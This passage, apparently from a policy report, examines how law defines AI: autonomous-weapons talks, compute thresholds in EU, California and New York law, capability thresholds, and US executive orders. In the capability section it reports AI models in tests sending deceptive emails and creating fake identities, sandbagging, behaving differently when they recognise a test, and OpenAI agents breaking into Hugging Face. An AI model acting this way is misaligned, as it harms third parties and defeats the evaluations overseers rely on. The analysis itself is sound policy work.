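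Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, ABC News reported. The Red Cross had asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. Once the conference began, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Between these positions, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives these details, drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

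Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other countries continued the talks informally. In the last hours Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions because, according to a Brazilian diplomat, they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument under the law of war and report in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be binding.

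The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty, although campaigners treated it as a defeat. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a proposal, sponsored by Russia itself, for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. That mandate specified a convention, however, while the Geneva decision specifies only an instrument. But in 2002 the CCW's own parties told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left by wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol.

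### What two more years may buy

The best argument for the result is that it kept Russia, China, the United States, India and Israel in the same process. These are among the states most likely to build and use the weapons. South Korea told the September meeting that rules would be practical and effective only if all major states took part, and South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, still warned against moving the talks elsewhere. When willing states took landmines and cluster munitions out of the CCW, they negotiated strong treaties, but the largest owners of those weapons never joined. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", while conceding that others might view it less favorably.

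The major powers also moved a little in September, when they accepted a shared description of the weapon and a link between human judgment and the law of war. China has long supported a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after agreement on definitions and scope. The September text provides at least part of that agreement, but it is unclear what would complete it. At the preparatory meeting, China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which suggests that it does not think conditions are ripe yet.

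Critics answer that a seat in the room is worth little if the occupant opposes any result. Russia wants the group to remain a forum for discussions, and Turkey does not want its work to lead to a binding instrument. Austria had warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle what the last one left open, and Panama proposed that if the parties did repeat it, they should at least cut the meetings to five days a year. The group had held 30 days of formal meetings in three years. (The United States, to be fair, asked for more sessions and for subgroups on technical questions.)

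Bangladesh warned in August that delay could let technology and strategy overtake whatever the group had agreed. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely. Once an army has built its tactics around such drones, its government has more to lose from a rule restricting them, so the same clause may be harder to agree on in 2028 than in 2026.

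Under the cost rule for open terms, postponing the choice of legal form seems easier to justify in 2023 than in 2026. In 2023, insisting on a treaty would probably have ended the talks, and leaving the form open produced a text on which most parties were willing to negotiate. In 2026 there was less to gain, because the parties already had that text. They did avoid a collapse, which might have sent the willing states to another forum, as in 1996. Whether that would have been a loss depends on how likely Russia and the United States are to accept binding rules within two years, and their statements in September and November suggest that this is not very likely.

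### Trump and Xi on human control

The same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen and produced even less text. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports both versions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said instead that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement ("SI" is the Trump administration's name for AI).

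China's account covers all AI, civilian and military, and uses the phrase its delegates have used in Geneva for years. Bessent's covers only military decisions, and "involved" is weaker than "control". The colonel was involved when she launched the drones, whether or not she could call them back. If she could not, her control would have ended at take-off, which would violate the Chinese wording taken literally. Even so, her drones would not be "unacceptable" under China's five traits.

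In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a much narrower statement, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was not binding either, but it concerned a single decision that very few people can make, and "control" has a fairly clear meaning there. The accounts from Shenzhen do not identify a particular decision, so neither government could easily show that the other had gone back on its word.

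## Defining covered AI models by training compute

The term "human control" has stayed vague partly because nobody has found a way to measure it. For frontier models, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have chosen something they can count, and each jurisdiction sets a threshold for training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication).

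### Why lawmakers count operations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. Both requirements are vague. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission decided that it could not feasibly list every ability that makes a model general. The Commission instead chose training compute, which combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It also called compute an imperfect proxy.

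Developers know a model's training compute before they know what the model can do, because they must reserve chips before training starts. The EU therefore requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so notice can be due before training ends.

The usual estimate rests on how language models learn. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, then backward to work out how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four:

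training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's threshold of 10^26.

Regulators can check the compute figure against the hardware. The Commission's second method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. The H100, a common Nvidia chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's example assumes that it reaches half of that. At this rate, 16,000 chips would need about 53 days to train the model. That is roughly 20 million chip-hours, which would cost 40 million dollars at an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. A developer that reported a tenth of the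 compute would have to explain how it used the chips for the other 48 days.

### Three laws and their numbers

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Effect of crossing it | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can contest this | The model is a "frontier model" | The model is a "frontier model" |
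| Revenue test for extra duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU AI Act's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations meets this test. The developer can argue otherwise but must supply the evidence, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. Those duties include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft. Good safeguards are no ground for exemption, because the model still counts as risky with them in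 place. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a full revision of the Act.

A separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the threshold after concluding that the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits. The criterion also requires that a model can generate language, or images or video from text, so it excludes a model that only transcribes speech, even one trained with 10^24 FLOP.

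The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

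California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties SB 53 imposes, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents. The law's definition of a covered model includes a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer above it cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model has limited capabilities.

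New York's legislature first tried to define large developers by spending, with a threshold of 100 million dollars spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to bring it into line with California's law. The amendments made the law more specific but also milder. They replaced the spending test with a revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from 10 million dollars to 1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

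Both state laws could still face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### What counts as one model

Counting a model's operations requires deciding where the model begins and ends. The Commission starts counting at the large pretraining run, in which the model learns general skills from a huge dataset. It treats anything the same developer does to the model afterwards as part of that model's lifecycle.

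Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining, then makes one version for programmers and another for doctors, spending a further 1.5 × 10^24 on each. If the two versions are one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If they are two models, each has received 9.5 × 10^24 and neither exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The broad definition of a lifecycle supports counting them as one model, but the purpose of counting compute supports treating them as two, because compute is meant to indicate capability and neither version has benefited from the other's training. "Model" is therefore ambiguous here, even though the threshold is an exact number.

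The estimate also need only be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25. Some tolerance is unavoidable because developers must estimate before training starts, but it makes the threshold imprecise.

California counts the compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This avoids the worst loophole, which would be to count only pretraining. But "material" is vague, and the compute threshold does not define how large a change must be to qualify.

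### Who answers for a modified model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that further trains another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the further training used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

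For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify it, as much as the EU's threshold for a new model, without becoming its provider. The Commission reasons that training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a large model, so a threshold relative to the original model's compute treats large and small models alike. This is sensible for ordinary fine-tuning but less convincing for a company that uses the 10^25 FLOP to teach an existing model a dangerous skill, because a narrow skill may need little compute.

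If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with the general threshold. A third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, so the company that used 10^25 would then be a provider. The legal consequences of the same modification thus depend on whether the original developer disclosed its compute figure. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test for now and describes the test as mainly a rule for the future.

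### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, count the compute used to generate this data toward the cumulative total. Under the guidelines, this includes compute used for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

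Whether developers must count the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data can decide whether the law applies. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose one trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the developer got them by generating ten trillion with an earlier model of the same size and discarding nine trillion. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a model of this size, so the ten trillion tokens took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. If the developer had to count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

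A third answer is that compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data need not count, because it may be impossible to tell that data apart from other public data. The developer could then bring its total back to 8.4 × 10^24 by publishing all ten trillion tokens, without changing the model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what scored well. California's definition names it, and the EU guidelines cover it because it directly updates the parameters, though they exclude the auxiliary models that score the attempts. California's wording, as Orrick gives it, does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 for generating data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if generating data is part of training, and 9 × 10^25 if it is not. A developer that wanted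 to stay below SB 53's 10^26 threshold would therefore prefer to exclude data generation. New York could settle the question more easily, since the amended RAISE Act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules.

### Small models with large parents

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability for far less compute. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model need not count towards the small model's total. But the guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, and they treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the original model's lifecycle. One law firm, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), interprets the guidelines to mean that smaller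 variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger ones did. The express exclusion is the stronger argument about how to count compute, but the firm's reading is not unreasonable for a developer distilling its own model.

The first text of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than 5 million dollars in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final text leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The developer of the large parent model is still covered if that model passes the threshold, but somebody else who distils it may not be.

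### Gains after pretraining

For several years the most visible progress came after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Yet they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

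A threshold that includes reinforcement learning captures some of this improvement, but perhaps not much. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion, estimates that reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. If the two were equal, counting both would double the total. A model pretrained with 6 × 10^25 operations would then exceed California's threshold, while one pretrained with 4 × 10^25 would remain below it, although both may have improved enormously.

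None of the three thresholds counts the computation a model uses to answer. A company could let the same model reason for ten times as long and get better answers without adding to its legal total. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* observes that longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so the gains may depend on what users let a model do.

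### Better recipes

A fixed threshold also weakens as developers learn to get more from each operation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had made the same compute 12 times as effective, and better models had made it 3.7 times as effective.

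The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to a roughly 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. If that rate held for frontier models, then in about three and a half years developers could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that needs 10^26 today. California's threshold would then no longer cover some models as capable as those it was written to cover, and the EU's would barely cover them.

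The rate may not hold for models near the EU's threshold. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of that threshold, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also argue that much research on model design made larger runs possible, which would push developers over a compute threshold sooner.

### Seven times faster

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code held out of training. The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster.

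For a compute threshold, the cause of an improvement matters more than its speed. If OpenAI trained much larger models, their FLOP counts rose too and the threshold worked as intended. If it found better methods, the models improved without a matching rise in the count. The loss figures alone don't show which happened. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) thinks both did, writing in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used far more compute. If so, some of the jump would be a one-off. The held-out sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

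OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss would reflect better methods, which a compute count misses. But it also depends on each company's data and on how the company splits text into tokens, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

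Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. A limit on pretraining loss might therefore slow progress by half at most, if the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain. Unlike pretraining loss, training compute includes reinforcement learning, and an auditor can check it against invoices.

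Some compute never goes into a released model. The EU guidelines leave out exploratory research that yields better training techniques, because it improves the model only through what people learned. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that rules should restrict this compute. In Tadepalli's model, software progress grows with research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed progress by about 37 per cent (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). A developer could do that without bringing any single model nearer to 10^25. Regulators would find research compute much harder to track, because they would have to add up thousands of small experiments instead of one large run.

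### What certainty costs

A compute threshold lets developers know whether a law covers a model before they pay to train it. The developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 model can tell, without a regulator's opinion of the model, that it has duties under EU law and that SB 53 does not apply. The doubtful cases, such as the two versions of one pretrained model, lie close to the threshold. Few of the phrases that the Geneva delegates fought over classify ordinary cases so easily.

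The drawback of a compute threshold is that a developer can comply with its letter but not its purpose. It can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under a 10^26 threshold, publish its synthetic data, distil a larger model, or shift compute from training to inference. The Oslo treaty made such evasion harder for makers of cluster munitions by imposing five conditions at once, whereas a compute threshold is mostly one condition. Developers probably have little incentive to evade today's laws, since publishing a safety framework costs less than selling a worse model. That incentive would grow if the laws imposed heavier duties.

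A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross 10^25 with models that are far from the frontier. The EU allows for this by letting a developer show that its model is no longer among the most advanced. California and New York use the revenue test, which is less precise because it spares small companies the heaviest duties regardless of what their models can do.

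The EU's structure resembles that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which officials monitor listed chemicals but a broader criterion determines what counts as a weapon. The Commission can cover models below the compute threshold and exclude models above it. But it interprets "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, not as a fixed level. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it might no longer be among the most advanced. Its developer could then contest the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. If the developer succeeded, the Commission would have to designate the model to keep it covered, and the criteria for designation also refer to capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

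California's law has no such movement built in. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

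## Defining covered AI models by capability

Lawmakers count training operations because they cannot easily measure the model capabilities that worry them. A capability threshold is meant to measure these directly, so developers cannot avoid the rule by distilling a small model from a large one. But someone has to turn a word such as "dangerous" into a test, and that takes several choices on which reasonable people differ.

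### From a word to a decision

Suppose a regulator wants to cover any model that is "dangerous at hacking". It first needs to choose a scenario, because the danger depends on who is using the model. A scenario with a foreign spy agency needs a much harder test than one with an amateur trying to break into a hospital's network, since spies can already break into hospitals.

Next the officials build a test of 50 simulated hospital networks and decide that a model is dangerous if it can break into 25. That threshold is as arbitrary as the 50-kilometre line in the rocket pact. Then a model breaks into 23, and someone has to decide what to do about it.

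A score of 23 out of 50 doesn't show that a model is below the threshold. A model that could enter half of all such networks would score between 18 and 32 on about 95 per cent of fifty-network tests, depending on which networks the testers happened to build. Testing on 500 networks would narrow the range to about 46 to 54 per cent, but realistic networks take a long time to build.

The regulator replaced a vague word with an exact number, but choosing the scenario, test and score still requires judgment. Whoever makes those choices largely decides which models the rule covers.

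### "High-impact" without a test

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by how a model ranks against other models, not by any particular danger. It requires an evaluation with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score a model must reach.

An annex to the Act lists criteria the European Commission must consider when it designates a model, including the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Besides the compute threshold, the only numerical threshold is for reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so if a model had mediocre test results and 50,000 business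 customers, the Commission would have to judge which mattered more. A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the law, addresses danger at a later stage. It asks each signatory to set its own risk tiers for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Commission therefore decides which models the law covers, but a developer initially defines what counts as too dangerous.

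### Two company frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. According to *Scoop* (Axios, September 2026), OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

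These definitions are far more specific than "high-impact", but they still contain vague words. "Meaningful" help could mean saving a week or rescuing a failed project. Testers cannot try a model on "many" hospitals and power stations, so the company has to infer what the model could do from simulations and from experts' attacks on selected systems. An internal advisory group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

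The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 required stronger protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving volunteers two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Experts graded the plans. Volunteers with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent.

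The phrase "significantly help" does not specify whether 2.5 times is enough. The volunteers also never entered a laboratory, so their better plans do not show that they could have made a weapon. Anthropic applied the stronger protections without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could no longer rule that out. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way.

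Both companies resolved doubtful cases by deciding in advance, or nearly so, whether to treat them as crossing the threshold. This seems to work better than a more exact definition would, because testers don't have to prove that a model lacks a capability. But the company that pays for the safeguards also judges how much doubt is too much, and it can rewrite its thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy substantially in February 2026.

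### What a score can hide

Tests go out of date. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a set, their scores can no longer be used to rank them, and a threshold of 25 networks out of 50 covers all of them. If the simulated networks or their solutions appear online, a later model may also have learned them in training, in which case its score will overstate its skill. A regulator can write new tests, but then has to show that a score of 25 on the new set reflects the same skill as 25 on the old one.

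Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of entering each simulated network on any one attempt. With a single attempt per network, it will enter about five of the fifty. With ten attempts, its chance on each network is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, so it will enter about 33. The same model goes from far below the threshold to well above it, and seven attempts would be enough to cross. Better instructions, better software tools and a little extra training can have similar effects, so a low score may only show that the testers ran out of time or money sooner than a determined attacker might.

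Testers therefore often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it could do at worst, but this has its own risks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests with internet access on and key safety filters off. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails.

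A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and a document saying that models that scored too well would be made to forget some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34 per cent of the questions right, compared with 99 per cent when it had a reason to do well. Testers call this sandbagging. The setup was artificial, but a capability threshold creates the same incentive, since a high score leads to restrictions.

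The UK institute ran into a related problem when it replayed its July test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often and remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or only better at recognising a test. Counting training operations has its faults, but the count doesn't depend on how a model behaves when tested.

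### The order of 2 June 2026

The United States chose a capability threshold for its federal review of frontier models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

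The same section asked the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

The order does not define a covered frontier model, but it names the person who will. In a treaty, this omission would be called silence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the missing definition with Congress in July and warned that narrow criteria or a developer's refusal to take part could leave gaps.

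The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that people briefed at the White House that day described a covered frontier model as closed-source, having state-of-the-art capabilities and posing national security risks. Neither of the last two terms was clearly defined.

If that account is right, the definition changed a good deal in two months. The order concerns cyber capabilities, which testers can at least try to score. "State-of-the-art" is a rank, like the EU's phrase, and "national security risks" might include almost anything. "Closed-source" describes how a company distributes a model, not what the model can do. The framework could therefore cover a model that a developer keeps on its own servers but not the same model published for anyone to download, even though officials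 can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies.

A practical argument for the exclusion is that the framework depends on developers who want to cooperate, and the most capable open models come largely from Chinese companies. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer says in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But an American company could publish an open model with the same hacking skills, and officials would have no agreed process for examining it before its release.

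The definition also applies too late to prevent harm during testing. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, but in one of the year's worst incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another.

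### Secret definitions and vague ones

If the NSA's director set the threshold at 25 of the 50 simulated networks, the definition would be clearer than anything in the EU's Act, but a developer outside the process could not use it because it would not know the number. Even if the White House published the term "state-of-the-art," a developer near the edge would not know whether it was covered, but the developer and anyone else could argue about what the term covers.

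A vague term can become clearer through argument if it is published. Developers propose readings, officials reject some of them, and courts or legislators settle the rest. If the term is secret, only people who have seen it can start that argument. Senator Nunn had a public record to quote in the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but a member of Congress who suspects that the NSA has changed its threshold does not.

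| Definition | Who can read it | Who can contest its use |
|---|---|---|
| EU "high-impact capabilities" | Anyone | The developer, before the Commission and the Court of Justice |
| Company thresholds | Anyone | Outsiders by criticism; in California, the attorney general if a large developer breaks its own framework |
| US "covered frontier model" | Officials and the companies they brief | Those companies, in private |

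Even the companies had trouble understanding the American definition. According to Axios, the White House presented the framework at the August meeting but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so they had to rely largely on memory. One source summed up the vague definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without having seen the framework.

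A company that dislikes a voluntary definition can stay out, so the right to contest it matters less. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. In the law firm briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues found no penalties for staying out, but expected that a company that did so might be less likely to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

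The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a developer watching these events would reasonably want to know where the threshold is, and could not ask a court to clarify it.

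Some secrecy is justified here. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train on them, and foreign governments would learn what the agency can and cannot measure. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the standards, as an examination board publishes its syllabus but not its questions. On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups asked the president for roughly this in a letter published by ARI (2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, which seldom agree on regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models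 remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished the day after the letter.

Some members of Congress want a civilian agency to make this decision instead. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in such an agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". That would make the definition easier to contest, though the agency would still have to work out what "state-of-the-art" means.

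### When all AI became "Super Intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order the president signed on 29 September 2026, tells the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order sets no capability threshold for the new term. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that it defines Super Intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of AI. The usual federal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes spam filters.

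Almost everyone else uses "superintelligence" for a mind, not yet in existence, that would surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still say AI. Trump defended the new name on 4 December by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super". His order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Until Congress enacts one, existing legal definitions stand.

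The order has turned "super intelligence" from a vague term into an ambiguous one. If Northland and Southland promised to notify each other before deploying "super intelligence", Northland might follow Washington's usage and have to report every new spam filter, while Southland might follow the usual meaning and have nothing to report. The two states would then disagree about which meaning applied. Drafters can avoid this by defining the term in the text or by using another one.

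The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its commitments. The accord doesn't need to define a covered model to establish who has duties, because only the signatories do, however capable another company's models are. But auditors still need to know which systems to examine and against what standard. Reuters reported in December that the companies must form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

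### The traits of a precursor

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses the word in roughly its ordinary sense. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI.

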